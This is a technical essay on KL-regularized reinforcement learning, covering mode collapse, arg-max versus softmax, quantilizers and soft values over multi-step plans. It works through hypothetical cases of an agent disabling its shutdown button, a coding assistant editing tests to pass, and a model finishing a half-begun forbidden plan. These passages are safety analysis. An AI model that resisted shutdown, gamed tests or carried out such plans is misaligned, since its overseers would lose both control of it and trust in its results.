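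### Why training without a penalty approaches the hard rule

Reward training with no penalty tends toward always taking the best action, even when two actions differ only a little in reward, though a trained network isn't literally a hard maximizer. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Turner and Einhorn, illustrates this with a choice between pizza and cookies, where cookies earn somewhat more. PPO keeps raising the log-odds of cookies without limit, while a softmax over the rewards would stop at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. A reward gap of about 1 produces that split at β = 1 when both actions start out equally likely.

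A second example shows the mechanism. A language model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. Training subtracts a running estimate of the situation's value, initially zero, from each reward and adds the result to the chosen word's logit (its log-probability before normalization).

The first "wedding" scores 1 above the estimate, so its probability rises to 73% and the estimate rises to 1. A "party" now scores 0.5 below the estimate. Its logit drops, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%, and the estimate falls to 0.5. The next "wedding" scores 0.5 above the estimate, and its probability rises to 88%. Each time the model alternates between the words, "wedding" becomes more likely.

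Turner and Einhorn propose comparing each reward with an estimate for the chosen word instead. Once those estimates reach 1 and 0.5, the differences are zero and the two logits stop changing, having risen by exactly 1 and 0.5. In this simple setting, the result is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward), which is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1. Both depend on the scale of the rewards in the same way, so multiplying the pizza and cookie rewards by ten raises the probability of cookies from 73% to 99.995%.

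They have little evidence beyond such toy cases. They trained a very small transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. With PPO, the network immediately settled on the best fixed pattern of play. With the modified rule, it kept mixing its moves, but the results varied between runs, and the move probabilities may have been drifting toward even odds regardless of the rewards. Turner also now thinks that training on human feedback is less to blame for repetitive language models than he believed when he wrote the analysis.

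Commenters disputed the diagnosis. One of them argued that the swinging estimate comes from the learning rate in the example and that the collapse has another cause. The mathematics in Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supports the commenter, since the collapse occurs there with exact averages and no noise at all. They let a softmax policy climb the gradient of average reward continuously. The log-ratio of any two outcomes then changes at a rate equal to the first outcome's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average) minus the same product for the second. With two actions whose rewards differ by δ, this comes to

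dL/dt = 2p(1−p)δ

where L is the log-odds of the better action. The rate is positive whenever δ is, however close p is to one, so L never stops rising. A smaller gain only makes the climb slower. Solving the equation, an action that starts at 1% reaches 50% after a time of about 54/δ, with time measured so that the learning rate is one. A gain of 0.01 takes a hundred times as long as a gain of 1 and ends in the same place.

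If we add the KL penalty to the objective, the equation becomes

dL/dt = 2p(1−p) · ( δ − β(L − L_ref) )

where L_ref is the log-odds under the reference. Now the climb stops when L − L_ref = δ/β, the shift derived above. Without a penalty the gain determines how fast the policy moves, and with one it also determines where the policy stops. Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as independent of entropy bonuses and KL regularization. That is right about the pull of the reward term, but the penalized objective as a whole has a resting point short of certainty. They do say that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning.

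An unpenalized training run can end well before the better action becomes dominant. An action that starts at one in a million needs a training time of about 500,000/δ to reach even odds. If training stops well before then, the action stays rare because the run was too short, not because of any property of the optimum.

### Arg-max or softmax

In the comments on Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, LessWrong users argued over how much the case for worrying about AI weakens if the argument about restrictions needs a hard maximizer. The essay opposes designs in which an agent searches all possible plans for the one that some evaluation scores highest (the "arg-max"). Turner objects that such a search finds plans that the evaluation wrongly scores highly.

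Wei Dai replied in a comment that an AI that doesn't take the arg-max will lose a fair economic contest against one that does. Turner thought this was backwards, and argued that an arg-max agent violates the non-adversarial principle internally because it has to protect its evaluation against the plans it is searching for. This wastes computation on plans that, for the most part, a sensible agent would never consider.

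Over a fixed set of actions, the optimal policy's average reward falls short of the hard maximizer's by at most β · log(1/π_ref(best)), where "best" is the highest-reward action. This follows because Z is at least π_ref(best) · exp(r_max/β) and the average reward is at least β · log Z. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 if the reference takes the best action half the time and 0.46 if it takes it 1% of the time. Whether a competitor could exploit such a shortfall depends on what a unit of reward is worth.

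Commenters on the pizza-and-cookies post raised two choices that seem too clear to leave to sampling. One was between ice cream and a slap in the face, where an agent that kept sampling from a softmax would regret it forever. In the other, a warehouse robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker. If the robot sampled from a softmax over those two rewards at β = 1, it would risk the injury about once in 24,000 choices, which is far too often for a machine that shelves boxes all day. At β = 0.1, or with a reference that almost never injures anyone, the rate is negligible. Turner instead answered that reward shapes the circuits that make an AI's decisions, and that one doesn't need to reinforce a line of reasoning infinitely to get an AI that reasons correctly.

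Another commenter on Turner's essay argued that a competent planner wouldn't use an arg-max. A real planner can only estimate what each plan is worth, and its estimates become less certain the further ahead it looks. If it picks the highest of many estimates, it is mostly selecting for noise. Methods that handle uncertainty properly behave more like a softmax, so the commenter concluded that safety arguments assuming an arg-max rest on a mistaken premise.

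Wei Dai asked which arguments would actually fail if the arg-max were replaced with a softmax, and offered one that seemed to hold. In his example, a superintelligence with a flawed utility function ignores orders to shut down because shutting down has lower expected utility. With a softmax, it would still stay on with probability close to one, because the expected utility of staying on is vastly greater.

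The commenter answered that this example assumes the developers have already failed completely. The commenter was disputing the argument that any slight flaw in the utility function ends in catastrophe because optimization magnifies it. In the commenter's view, uncertainty about the far future outweighs such small differences, and agents with quite different utility functions end up pursuing much the same goal, the power to act later. Wei Dai still didn't see why the argument about slight flaws would fail with "softmax" in place of "arg-max". The reply also isn't very reassuring in the shutdown case, since an agent that wants the power to act later has a reason to stay switched on.

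In the shutdown example, the formula supports Wei Dai's position. If the operators are certain to press the cauldron robot's button, disabling it is worth a full unit of utility. At β = 0.1, that gain adds ten nats to the log-odds of disabling the button, raising its probability from 1% under the reference policy to 99.6%. Arguments fail if they need only *some* positive gain, such as the argument that the robot will pour extra water for another hundredth of a percent. The two sides mostly disagreed about how large the gains would be, which the choice rule can't settle.

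Dymetman notes that reinforcement learning researchers call the general formula softmax, but softmax usually has a uniform reference. With that reference and β = 0.1, the robot would disable the button 52.5% of the time for a reward gain of 0.01. The rate stays near 1% only if the reference rarely disables buttons.

In the same thread, Charles Foster argued that sampling from a model of plausible plans differs from searching for the best-scoring plan. A commenter replied that this kind of sampling maximizes utility minus a KL penalty for deviating from the model, so the standard worries about arg-max might still apply. Someone else countered that sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from GPT-3 should give something reasonable, while searching for the single best-scoring text would probably return the word "good" 600 times.

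The commenter answered that the KL term applies to a whole distribution rather than penalizing each text separately, and that no search over single texts can reproduce it. Suppose an agent subtracted β · log(1/π_ref(a)) from each action's reward and then took the single best action. With β = 0.1 and a 1% reference probability of disabling the button, it would still be a hard maximizer, but it would switch at a gain of 0.46 instead of zero. It would never disable the button below that gain and always disable it above. The KL-optimal robot's probability of disabling the button instead rises smoothly with the gain, and is 50% at 0.46.

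## Why do actions the reference finds rare stay rare, and how large a gain changes that?

The cauldron robot with a 1% reference rate disables its button half the time at a gain of 0.46, when β is 0.1. That figure is a threshold gain, the reward gain that lifts an action from its reference probability to a stated one. With two actions, the rare one starts at log-odds of log(p0/(1−p0)), where p0 is its reference probability. A gain of δ adds δ/β, and even odds correspond to log-odds of zero, so

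threshold gain = β · log( (1 − p0)/p0 )

| Reference probability | Threshold in units of β | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.138 | 0.0138 |

If the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, no gain can exceed 1. The one-in-a-million action therefore can't reach even odds at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 a gain of 1.4% of the reward range is enough.

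For a target probability q other than one half, the threshold changes by β · log(q/(1−q)), which is −4.6β for a target of 1% and +4.6β for 99%. Any action that starts below 1% therefore needs an additional gain of 9.2β to go from 1% to 99%, and its rarity only affects how much gain it needs to reach 1%. The one-in-a-million action reaches 1% at a gain of 9.2β and 99% at 18.4β.

A reward gain below β adds less than one nat to an action's log-odds, so a rare action stays rare. But if the action is a failure with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures, and such a gain could add up to about 1,700 more.

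The protection also grows slowly, since each tenfold drop in the reference probability adds only 2.3β to the threshold, the gain needed for even odds. Making a forbidden action a thousand times rarer in the reference, from 0.1% to one in a million, only doubles the threshold, and doubling β does the same. It is therefore hard to offset a cut in β by making an action rarer. If β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the reference probability of an action must fall from 0.1% to about 10⁻³⁰ to keep the threshold at 0.69.

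The logarithm makes the threshold easier to estimate. Few developers can measure a one-in-a-million rate accurately, but an estimate wrong by a factor of ten shifts the threshold by only 2.3β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same condition in a small simulation. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference made each output in the lower-reward group 6.7 times as likely as each one in the higher-reward group. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy favored the common group at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

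### A cap on amplification

How much more likely can the optimal policy make any action, whatever the rewards of the others? By the formula for the optimum,

π*(a)/π_ref(a) = exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it can't be smaller than exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. The numerator can't be larger than exp(r_max/β). Therefore

π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min)/β )

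With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply an action's reference probability by at most e¹⁰, about 22,000. A one-in-a-million action can then reach at most 2.2%, and a one-in-a-billion action about two in 100,000. A developer can calculate these limits without knowing which actions the reward function overrates, as long as the rewards stay within their range. At β = 0.01 the cap is about 10⁴³, which is too large to be a useful limit.

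A tighter version uses the reference policy's average reward, r̄. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z is at least exp(r̄/β), and

π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp( (r(a) − r̄)/β )

If the reference's average reward is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, no action can beat that average by more than 0.1. At β = 0.1, an action can then become at most 2.72 times as likely. If the average is only 0.1, the limit at the same β is about 8,100 times. Rare actions, including rare ways of cheating, can therefore become much more likely on tasks where the reference does badly. In the earlier three-action example, the upper bound for editing the tests is 9.0 times as likely, and the true factor was 8.0.

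### Many rare variants, or one with a very high reward

An assistant can edit tests by, for example, deleting an assertion, changing an expected value or skipping a file, and it can word each edit in many ways. A developer cares about the probability that the assistant makes any such edit, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the versions.

Let p_C be the reference probability of a class C, and let A_C be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's actions within that class. Summing the optimal probabilities over the class gives

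π*(C) = p_C · A_C / Z

The odds of the class against everything else are

π*(C)/(1 − π*(C)) = p_C/(1 − p_C) · A_C/A_rest

where A_rest is the same average over the remaining actions. This is the two-action formula again, with β · log A as each side's effective reward. In the three-action example, the two permitted actions together have an effective reward of 0.991. Editing the tests, at 1.2, has a gain of 0.209 over them and would need 0.691 for even odds.

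Suppose there are a thousand ways to edit the tests, each with a reference probability of one in a million and all with the same reward. Together they have a reference probability of 0.1%, so the odds that a run contains some edit become even at a gain of 6.9β. Calculating the threshold from a single variant would give 13.8β, which overstates the required gain by a factor of two. At even odds, each variant still has a probability of only 0.05%, so a reviewer who searched for one particular edit would rarely find it, even though half of all runs would contain some edit.

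A single variant can also raise the probability of the whole class. Suppose β = 0.1 and one of the thousand variants earns 1 more while the other 999 earn nothing extra. The average gain within the class is 0.001, and if every variant earned that amount, the class would stay at about 0.1%. But the average of exp(gain/β) is 0.999 + 0.001 × 22,026 = 23.0, so the class rises to 2.25%, and the high-reward variant accounts for 96% of that. If its gain were 2, the class would reach 99.8%.

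The effective reward lies between the average reward of the class and its highest reward. If the rewards in a class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective reward is the average plus s²/(2β). At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.45, or 4.5β. A class of responses with erratic scores from a reward model can therefore gain probability over a class with the same average but steadier scores. This applies only when the error for a given response is the same each time it is scored, because noise that changes between scorings averages out.

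*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* treats each group of similar solutions as a single option with one effective reward. Such a model gives the groups the same probabilities as π* only if that reward equals β · log A_C, up to a constant shared by all groups. The plain average of the rewards in a group is too low whenever they vary.

### Lifting rare answers that are as good as common ones

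A rare answer gains nothing on a common answer with the same reward, because equal rewards preserve their reference ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, proposed a correction for cases where developers want the rare answer too. They choose a reward τ above which an answer counts as good, and take the good answer z that the reference finds most likely as an anchor. Every good answer y then receives the reward

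r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

while the other answers keep their original rewards. The second term is exactly the gain that y needs to become as likely as an equally rewarded z. Substituting the corrected reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up with the same probability. The bonus can be small. A proof that the reference writes a hundredth as often as the anchor needs an extra 4.6β, or 0.0046 at β = 0.001.

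In training, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it can reward only answers that the model already produces often enough to appear in a batch. If the range of rewards isn't known in advance, the algorithm sets τ at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

The first experiment asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one of the runs that learned the task collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With the correction, many runs learned the format and still produced the two answers about equally often. The equal-reward rule explains why ordinary training didn't correct the starting preference. But the optimum keeps the reference mix, so the rule doesn't explain a run that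 ends on 2 alone, and the training process must have added to the collapse.

On open-ended chat, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and evaluated it with another. The model scored 1.28 after training with RLOO, a standard algorithm, and 1.45 with the correction, with standard errors of about 0.1. The estimated number of distinct ideas among ten answers rose from 3.9 to 4.1, which is within the error, and a measure based on differences in meaning fell slightly. Combining the correction with a different penalty, the forward KL discussed below, raised the score to 1.60 and the number of distinct ideas to 4.6.

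The third test was a search for drug-like molecules with 10,000 reward evaluations per run. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, the corrected rewards yielded 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules. On the easier threshold of one task, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834. Most of these differences were no larger than the spread between runs. At another setting of a tuning parameter, the original algorithm found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for the correction is therefore strongest on the simplest task.

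The correction would also remove the protection that rarity gives against a forbidden action with a high score. In the three-action example with τ = 1, fixing the code and editing the tests both count as good, and fixing the code is the anchor. The corrected reward for editing the tests is 1.0 + 0.1 × log 900 = 1.68, which raises its optimal probability from 0.8% to 49.6%. A developer who uses the correction needs a reward that never scores a violation above τ.

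### Reversing the KL divergence

How far the KL penalty's treatment of rare actions is special becomes clearer when other penalties face the same two-action choice. Researchers often call the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL. The forward KL exchanges the two policies and averages over the reference's actions:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(a) · log( π_ref(a)/π(a) )

It grows when the new policy neglects something the reference does often, and it adds little when the policy takes up something new. Write p for the new probability of the rare action. Up to a constant, the objective is

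p·δ + β · [ p0 · log p + (1 − p0) · log(1 − p) ]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

δ = β · (p − p0)/( p(1 − p) )

and at p = 1/2 this is 2β(1 − 2·p0). The threshold gain never exceeds 2β, however rare the action. Moving half the probability to a new action roughly halves the probability of what the reference usually does, and that costs about log 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the new action was rare or extremely rare.

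The difference appears well before the action reaches even odds. At a gain of β, the condition reduces to p = √p0, so a one-in-a-million action rises to one in a thousand, compared with 2.7 in a million under the reverse KL.

Under the forward KL, the optimal policy can take an action to which the reference gives zero probability. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that the forward penalty stays finite when a policy takes such actions. With two actions and p0 = 0, the optimal probability is 1 − β/δ once the gain δ exceeds β. The reverse KL rules out such an action at any finite reward.

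In exchange, the forward KL preserves more of the common behavior. If a rare action has a reference probability of 0.1% and a gain of 10β, the optimal policy still takes the ordinary action 10% of the time, compared with 4.3% under the reverse KL, and the gap widens quickly at larger gains. But the forward KL doesn't help a rare answer overtake a common one of equal reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its general optimum as β · π_ref(a)/(Λ − r(a)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one, so two equally rewarded actions again keep their reference ratio.

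They also point out that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward KL when their developers meant to use the reverse. A developer relying on the penalty to keep violations rare would have to check which one their implementation estimates, because the thresholds for the two KLs differ by a factor of seven when p0 is one in a million.

Making rare actions easier to reach can help a model discover new solutions. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in the training of reasoning models, summarizes earlier work that weakened, removed or replaced the usual penalty, including with a forward KL. These changes can raise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, but they often make training unstable, with reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

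### A penalty that grows with the square

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions far more heavily:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ ( π(a) − π_ref(a) )² / π_ref(a)

For two actions it equals (p − p0)²/( p0(1 − p0) ). With a weight of β/2, maximizing the expected reward minus the penalty gives

δ = β · (p − p0)/( p0(1 − p0) )

For small p0, the threshold for reaching p = 1/2 is about β/(2·p0), so it grows in proportion to 1/p0 rather than log(1/p0). A weight of β/2 makes the comparison fair because, under all three penalties, very small gains then raise the probability by p0(1 − p0)/β per unit of reward. The penalties' effects differ only when p moves away from p0.

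| Reference probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared, weight β/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2β | 1.6β | 4.4β |
| 0.1% | 6.9β | 2.0β | 500β |
| one in a million | 13.8β | 2.0β | 500,000β |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak when the reward comes from a model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference policy's responses. The reward model's error on a new policy can grow with that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, so they penalize that divergence.

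Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four actions and n comparisons. The reference takes a safe action, with reward 1/2, half the time. It takes a good action, with reward 1, and a bad action, with reward 0, with probability 1/(2n) each. The fourth action also has reward 0. With substantial probability, neither the good nor the bad action appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. The bad action then appears to have a gain of 1/2 over the safe one, which the reference takes n times as often. Under the usual KL penalty, the bad and safe actions become equally likely when β · log n = 1/2. With a thousand comparisons this happens at β = 0.072, and below that value the policy takes the bad action more often than the safe one. The method of Huang and colleagues gives the bad action a probability of at most about 1/(βn), or 1.4% at the same β.

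A chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an action's probability to exactly zero. With two actions, the rare one reaches zero when its reward is lower than the other's by a threshold slightly above β. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary KL term, which keeps every probability positive. With both terms, the threshold gain is the sum of the thresholds for each term alone. The cap on amplification is lower than with KL alone, falling from exp(range/β) to roughly 1 + range/β, where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

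The same cap also limits rare actions that really are better. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 0.1% of its attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy solves it 95.7% of the time under the usual KL penalty, but only 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared penalty. Lowering β raises the chi-squared policy's success rate, but β must fall to about 0.002 for it to reach half. Whether the cap is worth this loss depends on how far the developer trusts the reward on rare actions. A program that checks a proof deserves more trust there than a reward model trained on a few thousand human judgments.

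### Quantilizers

A quantilizer sets the cap directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. The agent ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, such as the best 10% when q = 0.1.

Within that top fraction, the reference probabilities have to be divided by q to sum to one. Actions below it get zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever remains. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

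π(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q

Capping how much more likely each action can become than under the reference also limits the expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected harm of acting on the reference distribution. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty has a similar guarantee, with a factor of exp(reward range/β) instead of the quantilizer's 1/q, but that factor depends on the scale of the rewards.

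With two actions, a quantilizer takes a rare action that has the higher utility with probability p0/q, or 1 if p0 is at least q. The size of the gain has no effect. Like a hard maximizer, a quantilizer responds fully to the smallest advantage, but it cannot raise the action's probability above this cap. If p0 is below q/2, no gain produces even odds. The next table gives the probability of an action that the reference takes 0.1% of the time.

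| Reward gain | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared, weight β/2 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1β | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 1% |
| β | 0.27% | 3.2% | 0.20% | 1% |
| 2β | 0.73% | 50.1% | 0.30% | 1% |
| 10β | 95.7% | 90.0% | 1.1% | 1% |

The quantilizer is the least protective of the four when gains are tiny, but among the most protective when they are large. An operator worried about many small incentives to break a rule would therefore do better with any of the penalties, while one worried about a single, badly overrated plan would prefer the quantilizer or the chi-squared penalty.

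The quantilizer's cap also limits good actions. MIRI acknowledges that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces the benefits of a capable system along with the risks. A brilliant plan that the reference would propose once in a million attempts rises only to one in 100,000 at q = 0.1, however good it is. The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If ordinary actions sometimes do great harm, ten times their expected harm may be unacceptable. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when an agent makes the same kind of choice repeatedly.

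Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the cap helps. He divides the true value of an action into the stated reward and a hidden part the designer left out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part may include large losses but only limited benefits. If it may include large benefits but only limited losses, either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the stated reward gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives a guarantee.

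He also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards, using human play as the reference. Agents that maximized the flawed reward exploited it in all three. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading to the finish line, a one-legged robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizers in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the one-legged robot, at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation.

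## What happens when the action is a long response or a plan of many steps?

A language model's action is a whole response, which it writes one token at a time. The response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

Plans work the same way. Suppose a forbidden plan has five steps, and the reference policy takes each one 5% of the time once the earlier steps are done. It then completes the plan with probability 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. Each step adds β · log 20, or about 3.0β, to the threshold gain, for a total of about 15β.

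Only the unlikely steps count in this way. Any single wording of a long response is extremely improbable, but the threshold depends on the combined probability of all the responses that carry out the plan, as with the many ways to edit a test.

Small changes per step can also multiply into a large change overall. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy at most twice as likely as the reference to take any single step can still be 2^H times as likely to produce some response of H steps. For 20 steps, that is a factor of about a million.

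### The rule for a single token

Call the prompt plus everything written so far the prefix, s, and let a be a possible next token. To find how often the optimal policy writes a after s, add up the probabilities of all complete responses that begin with s and a, and divide by the total for all responses that begin with s. Each response y has probability π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z cancels, and so does the reference probability of s, which leaves

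π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s, a ] / E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

Both averages run over the ways the reference policy would complete the response. Now define

V(s) = β · log E[ exp(r/β) | s ]

and the rule becomes

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (V(s,a) − V(s))/β )

This is the single-choice formula with V in place of the reward. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that sampling token by token with this rule gives exactly the same distribution as the optimal policy over whole responses.

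V is called the soft value. It equals β · log Z before the first token and the reward r after the last. Each token's log-ratio, log(π*/π_ref), is the change in V that the token causes, divided by β, so a token that leaves V unchanged keeps its reference probability. If we add up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values of V cancel and the total is r/β − log Z, a standard result that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) restates.

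### Soft value and expected reward

The soft value V of a prefix is at least the average reward of the reference's completions, because the exponential gives high-reward completions extra weight. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that V moves from that average toward the highest reward as β shrinks, like β · log Z for a single choice. High-reward completions get extra weight because the optimal policy will go on to favor them. A prefix therefore leads to more reward under the optimal policy than under the reference, and V is that higher reward minus the penalties still to come.

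An earlier method, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), guides each token by the plain average reward instead. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, going left always earns 0.1. Going right earns 1 if the policy then makes a choice that the reference makes 5% of the time, and otherwise earns nothing. The plain averages are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, which favors going left. At β = 0.1, the soft value of going right is 0.70, because the policy can make the rare choice much more often than the reference does. If the reference goes each way half the time, the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time, while a policy guided by plain averages goes right 38% of the time.

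Zhou and colleagues also compared the two approaches on grade-school math problems. Guiding the policy with a learned soft value gave higher accuracy at a lower KL divergence than guiding it with plain averages. As they weakened the penalty, the policy guided by plain averages moved so far from the reference that it eventually did worse than the reference.

### A plan of five steps

Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 for completing the five-step plan and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.1. The reward multiplies the plan's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, so the plan's probability rises from about 3 in 10 million to 0.68%. Applying the token rule to steps shows where the increase occurs.

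| Steps already taken | Soft value V | Optimal probability of the next step (reference: 5%) | Reference probability of finishing | Optimal probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 5.6% | 0.00003% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 0.013 | 16.5% | 0.0006% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 74.7% | 0.0125% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 0.403 | 98.3% | 0.25% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 0.701 | 99.9% | 5% | 99.9% |

The optimal policy starts the plan barely more often than the reference does. Once it has taken two steps, it usually finishes.

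The threshold gain, the reward needed for even odds of finishing, explains the pattern. At the start it is 1.5, but the plan's reward is only 1. Each step taken lowers the threshold by 0.3, so after two steps it is 0.9, below the reward. The policy incurs almost no penalty for those two steps when it takes them at close to the reference rate. From then on, the penalty for making the remaining steps nearly certain is smaller than the reward.

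The rarity of a whole forbidden plan therefore offers little protection once the model has begun it. The rule depends only on the prefix, so it doesn't matter whether the model took the early steps by chance or a user pasted in a half-finished plan. In both cases, the optimal policy completes the plan 73% of the time from the third step on, compared with less than 1% of the time from scratch.

A developer who tests only how often the model takes the first step would need nearly 20,000 runs of each model to distinguish 5.6% from 5.0% with reasonable reliability. Tests that begin two steps into the plan would reveal the difference almost immediately.

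A penalty for completing the plan also has its main effect at the end. If finishing earns −1 instead of 1, the optimal policy takes the last step about twice in every million times it reaches it, but it still takes the first step 5.0% of the time. It learns to stop just short of the violation, and any harm from the earlier steps remains.

How likely the reference is to continue a plan therefore matters as much as how likely it is to start one. Suppose the reference took each of the last three steps only 0.1% of the time. With the original reward of 1, the optimal policy would then finish a plan that was already two steps along in about 2 of every 100,000 cases. A developer could aim for this by training the reference on examples of abandoning half-finished violations.

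Reweighting each step by the reference policy's average reward from that point would miss most of the effect, and the policy would complete the plan only about once in 100,000 attempts. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows more generally that reweighting tokens by ordinary advantages yields the whole-response optimum only under a special condition on the normalizing constants along each response.

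Soft values are also hard to estimate from samples. After two steps of the plan, there is only about a 12% chance that at least one of a thousand completions sampled from the reference finishes the plan. In the other 88% of cases, the estimate of V would be zero instead of 0.132. Zhang notes that a smaller β makes V depend even more on rare high rewards. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, small errors in an estimated value can compound over a long response.

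### Steps the model does not control

An agent's plan usually includes events the agent can't choose, such as whether a server responds. The soft value has to treat these differently from the agent's own choices. Zhang gives the simplest case, in which an agent has only one possible action, followed by a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or 0. Applying the whole-response formula to the entire sequence at β = 0.1 would make the winning toss 99.995% likely, even though no policy can change the coin's odds.

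The correct rule takes a plain average over chance events and uses the exponential average only over the policy's own choices. Suppose the reference takes such a gamble 1% of the time and otherwise does something that earns nothing. The gain from gambling is 0.5, and the optimal policy gambles 60% of the time. Treating the coin as one of the policy's choices would wrongly put that figure at 99%. A KL penalty therefore favors a plan that depends on unlikely choices over one that depends on luck, even if both succeed equally often under the reference.

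### Penalties on single tokens

The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over responses from the new policy. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and Cohen and colleagues use it to show that optimizing over whole responses is the same problem as optimizing over token-by-token policies. Splitting the penalty among tokens therefore doesn't change the objective.

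The way the penalty is applied to each token can affect training. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, each token's penalty can be treated as a deduction from the reward, and the update for a token then counts the deductions on all later tokens. GRPO and similar algorithms instead put each token's divergence directly into the training loss. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that this gives only part of the gradient of the whole-response divergence, because it leaves out how a token affects the model's choice of later tokens and therefore their penalties.

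Omitting later penalties has a large effect on the five-step plan. If training uses the exact divergence at each step but ignores the penalties on later steps, it settles on a policy that reweights each step's reference probability by exp(Q/β), where Q is the expected reward if the trained policy carries on from there. The probability of the last step rises to 99.9%, as before. Taking the fourth step then leads to the reward almost every time, with no deduction for the penalty on the last step, so its probability also rises to 99.9%. The same is true of each earlier step. The trained policy completes the plan 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.68% under the whole-response penalty. The plan reaches even odds at a reward of about 0.59 instead of 1.5.

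A training run might never reach the optimal policy, because the reference completes the plan so rarely that the sampled responses may not include a single success. The formula for whole responses also may not give the optimum of a token-level loss, even if both use the same β and reference.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends the token-level penalty for reasoning models and agents. Zhang and Ba found that the whole-response version, which penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They wanted to improve performance on math and search tasks, where the solution may be a long sequence of unlikely steps. But the whole-response penalty is much stronger at keeping a forbidden plan rare.

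Averaging the penalty over a response's tokens instead of summing it weakens the penalty. If every response has exactly 1,000 tokens, averaging is equivalent to dividing β by 1,000. When lengths vary, the penalty's weight depends on the length of each response, so the simple formula for the optimum no longer applies.

### Changing only the answer

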